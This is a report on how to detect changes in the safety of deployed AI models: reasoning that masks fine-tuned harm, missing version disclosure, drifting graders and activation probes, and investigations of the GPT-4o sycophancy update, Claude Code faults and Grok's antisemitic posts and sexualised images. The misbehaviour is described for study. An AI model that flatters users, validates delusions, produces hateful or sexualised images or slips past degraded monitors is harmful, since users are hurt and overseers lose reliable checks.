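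When the test finds no change, Kaplan reports an equivalence bound, which estimates the largest change that could have gone undetected. He takes the 90 per cent confidence interval and finds the smallest symmetrical range around zero that contains it. If the interval runs from a fall of 2.9 points to a rise of 1.1, the bound is ±2.9 points. A customer who had decided beforehand that a change of 5 points would matter could treat the two versions as equivalent on those questions. If the bound were ±8, the customer could conclude only that the test was too small to rule out a change of that size.

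Scores on separate subjects are more informative than one overall score. In a preliminary run across seven subjects, a model trained entirely on harmful advice scored 2.6 points lower overall, within the noise, but its self-interest score fell by about 18 points. Kaplan wrote new questions for the main study because a subject picked for its large change will usually show a smaller one on a second test. On the new questions, the self-interest score fell by 12 points.

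These questions are designed to elicit unacceptable answers, and many do so often enough that testers can detect a change from a few hundred replies. That makes the test practical for outsiders, who can't grade millions of live conversations. But a fall of 12 points on these questions can't be converted into a number of harmful answers per 100,000 conversations, because nobody knows how often real users ask similar questions.

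### Reasoning can hide a change

Kaplan's most striking result came from testing the same fine-tuned Qwen models with and without reasoning. The table shows the drop, in percentage points, in the share of acceptable answers on self-interest, compared with a model trained only on correct advice. Kaplan did not train Llama at the two lower levels.

| Harmful share of training answers | Qwen, reasoning on | Qwen, reasoning off | Llama |
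|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | 4.7 | – |
| 50% | 0.9 | 15.0 | – |
| 75% | 1.2 | 30.4 | 18.6 |
| 90% | 8.7 | 36.1 | 26.5 |
| 100% | 12.1 | 42.9 | 30.6 |

The model trained on 75 per cent harmful advice was indistinguishable from the one trained on correct advice when reasoning was on, with an equivalence bound of ±3 points. The same weights scored 30 points lower with reasoning off. On medical questions it had not seen in training, the model gave harmful answers to 2 per cent with reasoning on and 42 per cent with reasoning off.

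A small amount of reasoning hid most of the change. In a separate experiment, the fall for the 75 per cent model shrank from 21 points with no reasoning to 5 points after 256 tokens of reasoning, even though Kaplan usually had to cut the reasoning off before it finished. Replacing the reasoning with rows of dots or a repeated sentence also seemed to hide some of the change, but this result is less certain.

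Only 6 of the 349 replies from the 75 per cent model combined unacceptable reasoning with an acceptable answer, so the model does not seem to have been planning misconduct and then covering it up. One possible explanation is that the harmful training examples contained no reasoning, so they mainly changed how the model answers directly. Another is that reasoning gives the model's original safety training more influence over the answer. Kaplan's experiments don't show which explanation is right.

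Measurements of the model's internal activity did reveal the change. When 75 per cent of the training advice was harmful, an internal signal associated with seeking power had moved 71 per cent of the way towards its level in the fully harmful model. But training on correct advice had already moved the signal in the same direction, about twice as far as the harmful advice later did, without making the model's answers on self-interest less acceptable. As with the change detectors, a shift in the signal did not by itself mean that the model had become less safe.

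If a provider shortens a model's reasoning to save money, users may see a problem that tests with full reasoning missed, even though the weights are the same. Anthropic made this kind of change when it lowered the default reasoning effort in Claude Code, though the complaints there were about quality. Evaluators should test with reasoning both on and off where the service allows it, and record the setting each time, because an equivalence bound applies only to the setting used in the test.

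It is unclear how far the result extends to large commercial models. Kaplan used two models, with 8 and 9 billion parameters, and changed them by fine-tuning on bad advice, which is unlike an ordinary product update. Readings of the same model varied by up to about 3 points between servers, as much as the smallest change the test could detect. A model might also recognise the questions as a test. Kaplan found no sign that this affected the results, but did not test a model that was deliberately hiding a change.

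### Repeat tests of named services

Sam Paech's Spiral-Bench measures how chatbots respond to users who are drifting into delusion. One AI model plays a trusting user for 20 turns, and another grades the chatbot's replies. Paech ran it on GPT-5 in mid-August 2025, shortly after the model's release. In early October, for *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) ran 14 of the same opening prompts using the same model name in OpenAI's API, "gpt-5-chat-latest".

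In August, harmful behaviour such as flattery and encouraging delusions outweighed helpful behaviour such as disagreeing or suggesting professional help by about ten to one. In October, helpful behaviour outweighed harmful behaviour by a similar margin, according to the AI grader. Human graders who read the October conversations put the ratio of helpful to harmful behaviour at about 2.6 to 1.

Kirgis and colleagues also compared August and October results for the older GPT-4o, as a control. Its scores stayed roughly the same, so a general change in the test set-up is unlikely to explain GPT-5's reversal. But each model had only 14 conversations per date, and only the opening messages were identical. After that, the simulated user responded to whatever the chatbot had written, so a small early difference could grow over 20 turns. A null test, with the same 14 conversations run twice on one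 day, would have shown how much the scores vary by chance. A complete reversal is probably too large to be chance, but a modest change in such a small test would be hard to interpret.

OpenAI's documentation said the name pointed to whichever GPT-5 snapshot ChatGPT was currently using, so users had no promise that the model behind it would stay the same. Kirgis and colleagues conclude that safety testing is "practically for naught" if the system can change so much the next day. That warning is fair for names that can be switched to a different version, but too strong for a fixed snapshot, where earlier results remain useful as long as the provider keeps the filters and settings around it the same.

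The study also found large differences between the programming interface and the ChatGPT website. The graders rated each behaviour from 1 to 3 for strength, and the researchers added up the ratings for each turn. GPT-4o's average for harmful behaviour was 12.7 through the programming interface but 7.4 on the website. GPT-5's averages were closer, at 1.95 and 2.26. Most researchers use the programming interface because it is easier to automate, but a change they find there may be larger, smaller or absent on the website.

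*Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (Ford, Van Doren and Dix, 2026) tested eight model releases in two phases with prompts designed to produce harmful answers. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT models succeeded 8 per cent more often in the second phase than in the first. The increase came mainly from prompts that combined text with images, whose success rate rose by 18 per cent. Newer GPT and Claude models also refused less often than their predecessors.

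Here the second phase tested newer models, so a worse score doesn't show that any existing service had deteriorated. The effect on users depends on whether they were moved to the new model. If ChatGPT's operator replaced the old model with the new one, people who kept using ChatGPT got a system that was easier to attack with images. A business that had set its software to use the old snapshot was unaffected, at least until the provider withdrew it.

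### Knowing which version answered

An outsider can link a safety evaluation to a live service only if they know that both concern the same version of the model. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examines what nine AI developers and seven companies that host models make public about this. The nine developers in its August 2026 scorecard are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21.

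| What the developer makes public | Developers, out of 9 |
|---|---|
| Dated or numbered version names | 9 |
| Numerical safety results | 7 |
| Instructions for choosing a fixed snapshot | 5 |
| A central list of which snapshot each general name points to | 2 |
| The exact snapshot behind its safety results | 1, in part |
| A way to match a served answer to the evaluation of that version | 0 |

Developers publish a good deal about safety, but the results are hard to connect to the models users get. OpenAI's safety report for GPT-5, for example, gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", but doesn't specify which of the dated snapshots in OpenAI's API, such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07", produced them. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.7 comes closest to making this connection. It states that the evaluations used the final released snapshot, but some of the figures for dangerous abilities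 are the highest scores from several internal versions. Outsiders also can't confirm that the snapshot named in an API response is the one that produced it.

The model behind a general name can change quickly. DeepSeek's "deepseek-chat" went through ten documented releases in 19 months, about one every two months, so a researcher who tested it every three months would usually have been comparing different versions. DeepSeek listed these releases in its public notes, but software that called "deepseek-chat" would have switched versions without any change of name. Eight of the nine developers keep such notes, though only two mark the changes that matter for safety.

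None of the seven developers with both a chatbot and a programming interface disclosed which dated snapshot its chatbot was using. A model may also differ between hosts. Microsoft's Azure applies content filters to OpenAI's models that OpenAI's own interface does not. Only one of the seven hosts publishes the numerical precision at which it stores each model's weights. In September 2026, Amazon's hosting service was still due to offer a Claude model that Anthropic had withdrawn from its own interface in April.

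One model name can cover several systems at once. During Anthropic's infrastructure problems in 2025, faulty servers handled up to 16 per cent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, according to Chauvin and colleagues. If such a fault doubled the misbehaviour rate on the affected servers, the overall rate would rise by only 16 per cent. A small repeated test would probably miss that increase, even though users sent to those servers would face twice the usual risk.

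*The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, an audit presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, reached the same main conclusion about a different selection of 13 companies (seven developers and six hosts). None published enough information to connect a safety evaluation to the version being served. The audit also tested live services and found that their behaviour could vary with the host, the prompt's language and the date, including in a test repeated over 30 days. Without a public record of versions, it could not determine what caused these differences.

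Both reviews relied on public documents, so their agreement doesn't show that the companies lack internal records. A regulator with access to those records might be able to make the connection that outsiders can't. One researcher assigned the scorecard's scores, and a co-author checked the evidence but didn't score the companies independently. The scores measure disclosure, and a company that rarely changes its models could still disclose little.

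Better identification is technically possible. The hosting company Replicate labels each model version with a content hash, a short code calculated from the version's files that changes if the files change. It also keeps old versions available, so a researcher who records the code can request the same version months later. Developers of closed models could publish a similar code covering the weights, system prompt, filters and settings without revealing any of them.

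Until developers do this, outsiders can narrow down the cause of a change by running the same questions on three systems each time: the general product name, a dated snapshot and an open model on their own computer. If only the product name's score changes, the provider has probably switched that name to another version. If the dated snapshot's score changes too, the likely cause is a filter, setting or server that both share. If the open model's score also changes, the grader or the test set-up has probably changed.

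## Rates measured in live traffic

Replays and fixed test questions leave out new users, new uses and most of what happens over a long conversation. A provider can include all of these by grading a sample of current conversations. The resulting rate is closer to what users experience, but a rise is harder to interpret because the users, the system and the grader may all have changed since the last measurement.

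### From private conversations to a rate

In a January 2026 Anthropic study, Sharma and colleagues measured how often private conversations with Claude had what they call disempowerment potential. A conversation has this potential if it could lead the user to hold false beliefs (reality distortion), make value judgements that aren't their own (value judgement distortion), or act against their values (action distortion). For example, Claude might confirm a user's suspicion that colleagues are spying on them, call a user's partner "toxic", or write a break-up message that the user sends unchanged.

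The study had five steps:

1. The researchers drew a random sample of about 1.5 million consumer conversations from one week in December 2025.
2. A small, cheap model, Claude Haiku 4.5, screened out conversations with little bearing on the subject, such as purely technical ones. About 110,000 remained, or 7 per cent.
3. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, graded each of these as none, mild, moderate or severe for each form. No researcher read the conversations.
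4. To check the grader, the researchers compared its ratings with a person's on a separate set of conversations.
5. They calculated a 95 per cent confidence interval for each rate.

According to Anthropic's summary of the study, about 1 in 1,300 conversations had severe potential for reality distortion, 1 in 2,100 for value judgement distortion, and 1 in 6,000 for action distortion.

The first of these rates is based on about 1,140 conversations, which gives a confidence interval of roughly 6 per cent either side. That interval accounts only for sampling error, and errors by the grader could matter much more. If the grader wrongly rated just 1 per cent of the 110,000 screened conversations as severe, it would produce about 1,100 false cases, almost as many as it found. The human check covered only 50 conversations, too few to rule this out. A person rated them for the three forms and for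 four features of the user's situation, such as vulnerability. The grader matched the person's rating exactly 74 per cent of the time and came within one level 96 per cent of the time. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their rates as precise.

Screening makes the rates slightly too low. In a test on 5,000 conversations, the screening model dropped about 12 per cent of those that the full grader rated moderate or severe. An error like this has little effect on a comparison between two months if it stays the same in both.

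The rates also depend on how users behave. A severe rating for reality distortion means Claude confirmed delusions or made up information, but a conversation can be rated severe for action distortion because the user hands over many decisions. That rate could rise because users became more dependent, even if Claude answered each request as it always had.

The overall rate also depends on what people use the models for. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1 per cent of those about software. About 62 per cent of conversations went to Claude Sonnet 4.5, 22 per cent to Haiku 4.5 and 13 per cent to Opus 4.5. If their rates differ, the overall rate could change because users moved from one model to another.

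### A rise without a known cause

Sharma and colleagues needed old conversations to find out whether the rates had changed. Anthropic keeps ordinary Claude.ai conversations for only a limited time, but it keeps those that users have rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down for longer. The researchers graded 563,612 of these rated conversations from October 2024 to November 2025, about 43,000 for each full month. They used the same grader and instructions throughout, so a change of grader can't explain the trend.

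The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose over the year, sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10 per cent. The share in which users appeared to have adopted a distorted belief also rose that summer, reaching about 1 per cent in August before falling part of the way back.

The researchers checked whether a change in topics could explain the rise. The six topics with the highest rates made up a growing share of the rated conversations, but the rates within those topics also rose. Both the mix part and the behaviour part of the decomposition described earlier would therefore be positive, so a change in topics explains at most some of the rise.

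The release of two new models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, was another possible cause, because the increase came around the same time. Sharma and colleagues doubted that the release was the whole explanation because the rise was gradual. But a user may take weeks to become dependent on a chatbot, so a gradual rise doesn't rule out the models. A stronger reason for doubt, from Anthropic's summary, is that the most common mechanism of reality distortion was sycophancy, in which the model flatters users or agrees with them too readily, and Anthropic says that sycophancy has declined from one generation of its models to the next.

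The people giving ratings may also have changed. Signs that users were vulnerable, such as acute distress or isolation, rose more than the other three features of their situation. Sharma and colleagues doubt that people in general became that much more vulnerable in a year. Users may have become more willing to talk about their problems, or more vulnerable people may have started rating conversations. Even then, the models could still be a cause of the rise, because a warmer model could encourage people to confide in it.

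Better models could also have distorted the sample, because users would have had fewer ordinary mistakes to complain about. Troubling conversations would then make up a larger share of the ratings even if their number stayed the same. The proportion of thumbs-up ratings rose from 75.7 per cent in October 2024 to 83.7 per cent a year later, which fits this explanation. But a drop in complaints large enough to produce that shift would raise the share of troubling conversations by only about 11 per cent of its earlier value, which is probably too little to explain a sharp rise.

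There may also have been a feedback loop. Users gave conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential more thumbs up than average, so a model that produced more of them might have attracted people who wanted them. In months when mental health made up more of the ratings, the rate of disempowerment potential within that topic was also higher (correlation 0.92). This is weak evidence for a feedback loop, because any two figures that climb steadily over the same year will be highly correlated.

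Anthropic could have narrowed down the cause with more data:

- **A random sample from every month.** Anthropic could have graded ordinary conversations before deleting them and kept only the grades. A rise in those grades could not have come from a change in who gives ratings.
- **Rates for each model in the same weeks.** If the rate had also risen among people still using the older models, the new models could not have been the only cause.
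- **Records that follow the same users over time.** These would have shown whether existing users had changed or newcomers had raised the rate.
- **A replay.** Giving conversations from before May 2025 to the new models would have shown whether they answered the same people differently.

Giving the new models to a random half of users at first would have provided the most convincing evidence. Sharma and colleagues call for randomised trials and comparisons between models.

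### Which earlier rate to compare with

Live rates also change without a new model release. In the comparison by Williams and colleagues described earlier, the rates of most kinds of misbehaviour varied at least as much within one deployment as between adjacent ones. Only the largest changes between deployments exceeded the variation within them. Updates to system prompts may explain some of the variation within deployments.

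Weekly rates also vary by chance, especially for rare misbehaviour. GPT-5.2 encouraged emotional dependence in 12.6 of every 100,000 answers. At that rate, a provider that grades 30,000 answers a week would find about four cases on average, but could easily find two one week and six the next.

Comparing the last week before a release with the first week after it gives only weak evidence. The provider should check whether the new rate falls clearly outside the range of weekly rates seen before the release.

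A model can look better or worse depending on the baseline. The table shows some live rates from the study, per 100,000 answers, rounded to whole numbers.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful content | 11 | 38 | 18 | 39 |
| Harassment | 32 | 70 | 56 | 63 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 2 | 9 | 7 | 12 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 35 | 20 | 25 | 16 |
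| Unsafe answers about self-harm | 6 | 6 | 5 | 4 |

Hateful content was more than twice as common with GPT-5.4 as with GPT-5.2, but about as common as with GPT-5.1, so OpenAI could truthfully have reported either a doubling or no change. Comparing an update with the version it replaced is the right way to judge whether it did harm, while any decline in the service's safety over a year should be measured against a fixed early period. Neither comparison controls for changes in users, because these deployments ran at different times of year.

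Recent weeks make a better baseline in one respect, because their users and topics are closer to today's. Williams and colleagues suggest that using only the latest conversations might have improved their forecasts. But a moving baseline can hide a slow decline in safety. If a misbehaviour rate rises by 5 per cent a month, no single month's increase looks alarming, yet after a year the rate is 80 per cent higher. A provider should keep a fixed baseline alongside the recent one.

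### Published rates with and without an earlier figure

The OpenAI figures in the table are unusually useful to outsiders because the researchers applied the same graders to all four deployments. Anthropic's severe disempowerment rates from December 2025 have no earlier rates from the same graders to be compared with. The monthly series covers only rated conversations, and Sharma and colleagues warn against comparing its levels with rates in general traffic.

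OpenAI's October 2025 figures on mental-health distress also had no earlier figures to compare with. Besides the 0.07 per cent of weekly users with possible signs of psychosis or mania, the company estimated that 0.15 per cent expressed suicidal intent and another 0.15 per cent showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, Platformer reported. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, so 0.15 per cent is at least 1.2 million people. These figures are a baseline for later measurements, but they can't show whether distress was rising or falling at the time.

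Later comparisons will have to account for growth and for changes in who uses ChatGPT. In *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), OpenAI reported more than 900 million weekly users in February. If 0.15 per cent of them expressed suicidal intent, the same rate as in October, that would be about 150,000 more people. In *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026), OpenAI described growth across age groups, among users with typically feminine names and in more countries. A second distress rate could therefore differ from the first because ChatGPT had reached different people.

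OpenAI published one before-and-after comparison of the chatbot's own behaviour, estimating that an update had reduced unsatisfactory answers in sensitive conversations by 65 to 80 per cent. This is more relevant to the system's safety than a count of distressed users. But a percentage fall can't serve as the baseline for the next update unless OpenAI also publishes the rate itself and explains how graders measured it.

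### When the measuring tool changes

Replacing the grader can change a measured rate even if the new grader is as accurate overall as the old one. Sharma and colleagues tested two possible graders against the same human ratings. Claude Opus 4.5 matched them exactly 74 per cent of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.5 76 per cent, but Sonnet was wrong by two or more levels in about 10 per cent of ratings, compared with 4 per cent for Opus. If Anthropic had switched graders halfway through the year, that alone might have made the share of severe ratings jump.

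A change to an earlier filter can have a similar effect. If engineers retuned the screening model so that it missed 6 per cent of the troubling conversations instead of 12, the measured rate would rise by about 7 per cent, because the same grader would receive more of the cases that were already there.

Some monitors can become inaccurate when the model is updated, even if the monitors themselves haven't changed. One example is a probe, a small classifier that reads the numbers a model computes internally while processing text and looks for patterns associated with, say, a harmful request. Probes take little compute to run, but they depend on how one version of the model represents information, and an update can change that.

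Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two small open models, then updated the models in 12 ways without changing the probes. The main measure was how reliably a probe scored examples it should flag above others, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. This measure fell by at least 0.05 in 43 to 54 per cent of cases after fine-tuning, depending on the method, but in only 1 to 3 per cent after quantisation. Probes for personal information degraded most, and those that distinguish safe requests from similar-looking unsafe ones degraded least.

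The information was usually still present in the updated model, but the old probes no longer read it correctly. Duan repaired the probes by running the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new models and learning to translate the new internal activity into the old form. In a follow-up test, this worked in all 111 cases that needed repair.

A probe that still ranks prompts correctly can also give a misleading count, because it flags every prompt whose score reaches a threshold. If an update raises all the scores by the same amount, the ranking stays the same but more harmless prompts reach the threshold. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set thresholds to flag 1 per cent of harmless prompts and then updated the models. In the worst case, the share of harmless prompts flagged rose from 1.01 to 15.12 per cent. Yet the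 measure of ranking that Duan used changed by at most 0.0058 in each of the 18 main comparisons.

On a service with a million harmless prompts a day, that worst case would raise the number of false flags from about 10,000 to 151,000. A provider that counted flags would see an apparent surge in misuse just after releasing a new model. The false-alarm rate at least doubled in 10 of the 18 comparisons and fell by half or more in one. A loss of sensitivity in the monitor is more dangerous than a rise in false alarms, because the falling count of flags looks like an improvement.

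Shire and Kim corrected the false-alarm rate by running stored harmless prompts through the updated model and choosing a new threshold. This requires no new labels, but it doesn't show whether the monitor still catches harmful prompts, so the provider also needs to test it on known harmful prompts. The classifier's confidence is a poor substitute for this test. In simulations for *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026), safety classifiers could remain 70 to 75 per cent confident on average while their accuracy fell to 50 to 55 per cent, close to guessing. The paper recommends tying each classifier to one model version and testing it on labelled examples whenever the model changes.

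When a provider changes its grader, it can keep the series comparable by re-scoring old samples with the new one. For example, an old grader might find 20 harmful answers per 100,000 in January, and a new grader 30 in June. If the new grader finds 27 in the January sample, the comparable rise is from 27 to 30, or 11 per cent, rather than the 50 per cent calculated from the original figures. OpenAI did something similar with its difficult-prompt tests. After its graders changed, it recalculated GPT-5's scores to make them comparable with GPT-5.4's, according to Williams and colleagues.

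Re-scoring requires old conversations, which providers may have deleted to protect privacy. A provider that can't keep them can run the old and new graders side by side on current traffic for several weeks before switching. It can then use the ratio between the two graders' rates to adjust the older rates, though the ratio may not hold for earlier conversations if users or answers were very different.

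Probes that look for something in the model's own state, such as an intention to deceive, are harder to compare across versions. Running an old conversation through the new model shows how the new model processes the text, which may differ from how the old model did. The provider needs either the old weights, to recover the old model's states, or a second grader that reads only the text and can score both periods. In either case, people should label a sample from each period, because a new grader may recognise misbehaviour more reliably in the style of recent models than in the style of older ones.

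## User complaints and the investigations that followed

Users often notice that a system has got worse before the provider's own measurements show it. Their complaints don't require a grader or stored baseline, and they cover uses that nobody thought to test. But users can't see which version they are using, their complaints may not be independent because they read each other's posts, and many who get a bad answer never report it. The best way to judge complaints as evidence is to look at cases where someone later investigated the cause.

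### The flattering update to GPT-4o

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o on 24 and 25 April 2025, when about 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company regarded this as a possible safety problem, especially for users' mental health.

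Before release, the update did well on fixed tests of maths, coding and chat, and the small group of users who received it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers who chatted with the model said it felt slightly off, but their worries were about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of the tests required for release measured it. OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable numbers than to the testers' unease and released the update.

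The cause lay in training. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, a scoring system rates them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. The update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the score. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had each looked beneficial alone but together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. The A/B test also relied on thumbs ratings, along with side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. Because training had already pushed the model towards answers that users liked, the test's finding that users liked them gave little independent evidence that the answers were good for users.

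OpenAI watched usage and user feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. Neither this account nor the company's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, gives the number of complaints or the rate of sycophantic answers before and after the update, so outsiders can't tell how much the complaints added to OpenAI's internal signals.

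Afterwards, OpenAI said that behavioural problems, such as deception or a bad personality, could block a release even if the only evidence was testers' judgement. It began adding sycophancy tests to its release process and planned trial phases for volunteers. It also promised to announce even subtle updates and list their known limitations. It had not announced this one in advance because it expected users to notice little difference.

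### Claude Code in spring 2026

The complaints about Claude Code concerned a loss of quality, not safety, but they show that a provider can overlook a real fault for weeks.

On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium because long reasoning sometimes made the program appear frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort had produced slightly worse results and much shorter waits. Users soon complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent, and Anthropic restored the higher setting on 7 April. Anthropic already knew about the change and its effect on results, so it mainly learned from the complaints how much users minded.

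The second change, made on 26 March, introduced a bug. Anthropic meant to clear the model's old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Instead, the program cleared it at every later turn, and Claude became forgetful and repetitive. The faulty code had passed human and automated reviews, several kinds of tests and use by the company's own staff. Most tests never put a session into the state that triggered the bug, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce inside the company. Engineers needed more than a week to find the cause and fixed it on 10 April.

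On 16 April, after several weeks of testing had shown no decline, Anthropic added an instruction to the system prompt to keep final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3 per cent drop. They withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

A drop that small is easy to miss. If a model's success rate on programming tasks fell from 80 to 77 per cent, evaluators would need about 2,900 separate tasks per version to detect it, using the same 5 per cent significance level and 80 per cent power as before but the variance for common outcomes. They would need fewer if both versions attempted the same tasks.

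Anthropic began investigating in early March, but at first it could hardly distinguish the reports from normal variation in feedback. It later credited users who had sent feedback through the program or posted specific, reproducible examples. Stella Laurenzo, an outside user, analysed 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls and found that Claude had shifted to editing code straight away instead of reading it first. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* notes that these symptoms closely matched the causes Anthropic found, although the company's account doesn't verify everything in her report. Dated logs like these are better evidence than impressions, because another analyst can check when the behaviour changed and whether the tasks changed too.

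Anthropic responded by having more staff use the public build. It also promised to test every system prompt change more broadly, and to roll out changes more slowly if they might make the model less capable.

### Anthropic's faulty servers in 2025

Anthropic had faced a similar problem the previous summer, when users complained of inconsistent answers. The cause was three faults in the equipment and software that ran the models. According to Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the first affected a small percentage of Claude Sonnet 4 requests from 5 August and spread from 29 August. InfoQ reports that this fault sent requests to the wrong servers and was at its worst on 31 August. The second corrupted some answers from late August. The third, in the software that prepares programs for Google's chips, affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

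The three faults produced different symptoms in different places, so the reports did not point to a single cause. Anthropic opened a formal incident in early September, about four weeks after the first fault began. It had fixed the first two faults by 5 September and said a week later that it had dealt with all three causes. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reported that the company admitted the faults had gone unnoticed internally for too long. Anthropic thanked users whose detailed reports had helped to isolate the faults. It planned to run more sensitive tests in more places and to develop better tools for investigating complaints without compromising users' privacy.

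Anthropic also said that it never lowers quality because of heavy demand. If that is true, anyone who blamed deliberate cost-cutting had noticed a real decline but was mistaken about its cause. A complaint is much better evidence of what a user saw than of why it happened.

### Grok's instructions and its image editor

The Grok cases were safety failures. In February 2025, an xAI engineer instructed the chatbot to censor posts accusing Elon Musk of spreading misinformation. In May, an unauthorised change to the system prompt made it bring up "white genocide", a racist conspiracy theory, in conversations. X users spotted both problems first, according to *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations*. After the May incident, xAI promised to monitor Grok constantly.

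The "MechaHitler" failure came weeks later. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) gives xAI's timeline. An update went live at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, the company noticed the bad answers the next morning, and it disabled the bot after the update had run for 16 hours. Engineers then tried removing parts of the instructions and blamed lines that told Grok not to fear offending "politically correct" people, to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to keep its replies engaging. xAI removed the old code and published the new system prompt.

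This explanation comes from xAI alone, and Musk had announced another Grok update a few days earlier. But the sudden start fits xAI's account, and removing instructions one at a time is a good way to find the cause, because the model and the posts can stay the same.

In December 2025, xAI gave Grok an image-editing feature, and users could publicly ask it to undress people in photographs. Requests surged on 31 December, after Musk posted a Grok image of himself in a bikini. In the nine days starting that day, Grok posted more than 4.4 million images, up from 311,762 in the previous nine, according to Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*. They estimated that at least 1.8 million were sexualised images of women. Even if every image from the earlier period had been sexualised, the number of sexualised images would have risen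 almost sixfold.

Total harm therefore rose greatly, but these figures can't separate the effect of the new feature, which made the abuse easy, from that of Musk's publicity, which brought in people who wanted to use the feature. They also don't show whether Grok became more likely to comply with any given request, because they don't include the share of images that were sexualised in the earlier period.

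Estimates of that share after the surge also depended on what researchers counted. Conger and colleagues put sexualised images of women at 41 per cent or more. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, included men and children and found 65 per cent. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) counted people in minimal attire and found 53 per cent. The Center based its estimate of 23,000 sexualised images of children on 101 such images in a sample of 20,000, so sampling error alone gives it a margin of about 20 per cent either way. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* points out that the Center did not examine the prompts, so it could not distinguish altered photographs of real people from invented pictures.

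X restricted image generation to paying users on 8 or 9 January, and a few days later said it would block images of real people in revealing clothing. Ofcom (2026), the British communications regulator, opened an investigation on 12 January and kept it open after X announced the second restriction. Grok then mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The restrictions did not cover Grok's separate app and website.

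Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, sampled public conversations from 19 February to 27 March. An AI model flagged 2,643 of the 50,041 image conversations it could analyse, and a human reviewer confirmed 1,526, or about 3 per cent of those analysed. The difference between this rate and the Center's 65 per cent doesn't show how much the restrictions reduced abuse, because the two studies counted different things. The Center counted every kind of sexualised image, while Fontana and colleagues counted only conversations in which a user explicitly asked for intimate imagery of a real person and Grok complied. Nine users accounted for a fifth of the confirmed cases, so a few people leaving or joining could also have changed the rate noticeably.

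The 3 per cent shows that the restrictions had not stopped the abuse. In October 2026, Ofcom moved on to deciding whether X had broken the law. That month, The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cited Reuters tests in which Grok still made sexualised images of people even when told they had not consented.

### Complaints that an investigation did not support

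In autumn 2025, more and more users said that Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, was getting worse. The complaints clustered around the launch of a new model on 15 September, but OpenAI's staff had not noticed a decline, and its main usage figures did not show one. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes how OpenAI assigned a team to test every explanation it could think of.

The team moved all staff to the same setup as the public and improved the feedback command so that engineers could trace a complaint to the machine that produced the answer. It tested successive versions of the program, two months of prompt changes and each type of hardware. It also removed more than 60 feature switches, because each one could make users' systems differ.

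The team found no large fault that could explain a steady decline. It did find slightly worse results on some older hardware, and a bug that made answers switch language mid-sentence in less than 0.25 per cent of sessions. People were also connecting more outside tools to Codex, and more sessions ran so long that the program had to replace the conversation with a summary, which made the model less accurate. Some users said that tasks took longer, although response times had improved overall. In a few of the sessions they reported, the model was retrying tasks with longer and longer time limits.

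The complaints were therefore mostly wrong about a broad decline, but some described real faults. The investigation also missed a fault that Fitch, in *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, traces to a version released on 1 October. It affected only certain set-ups and produced no obvious error message. Fitch reported the cause on 8 January 2026, with a way to reproduce it, and OpenAI fixed it the next day. This fault can't explain the complaints from September, but it may account for some of the later ones. A careful search that found no large fault did not prove that every complaint was mistaken.

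### What makes a complaint informative

The time each fault stayed live varied widely.

| Fault | What users could notice | Time live |
|---|---|---|
| Grok's instructions, July 2025 | Antisemitic posts and praise for Hitler | 16 hours |
| GPT-4o update | Heavy flattery | About 5 days |
| Claude Code's lost reasoning | Forgetfulness and repetition | 15 days |
| Claude Sonnet 4's first server fault | Worse answers to some requests | 30 days |
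| Claude Code's lower reasoning effort | Less intelligent work | 34 days |
| Codex fault reported by Fitch | Slowness in some set-ups | 100 days |

The providers corrected the most obvious failures fastest. These cases include only faults whose causes someone eventually found, so the typical delay across all faults is probably longer.

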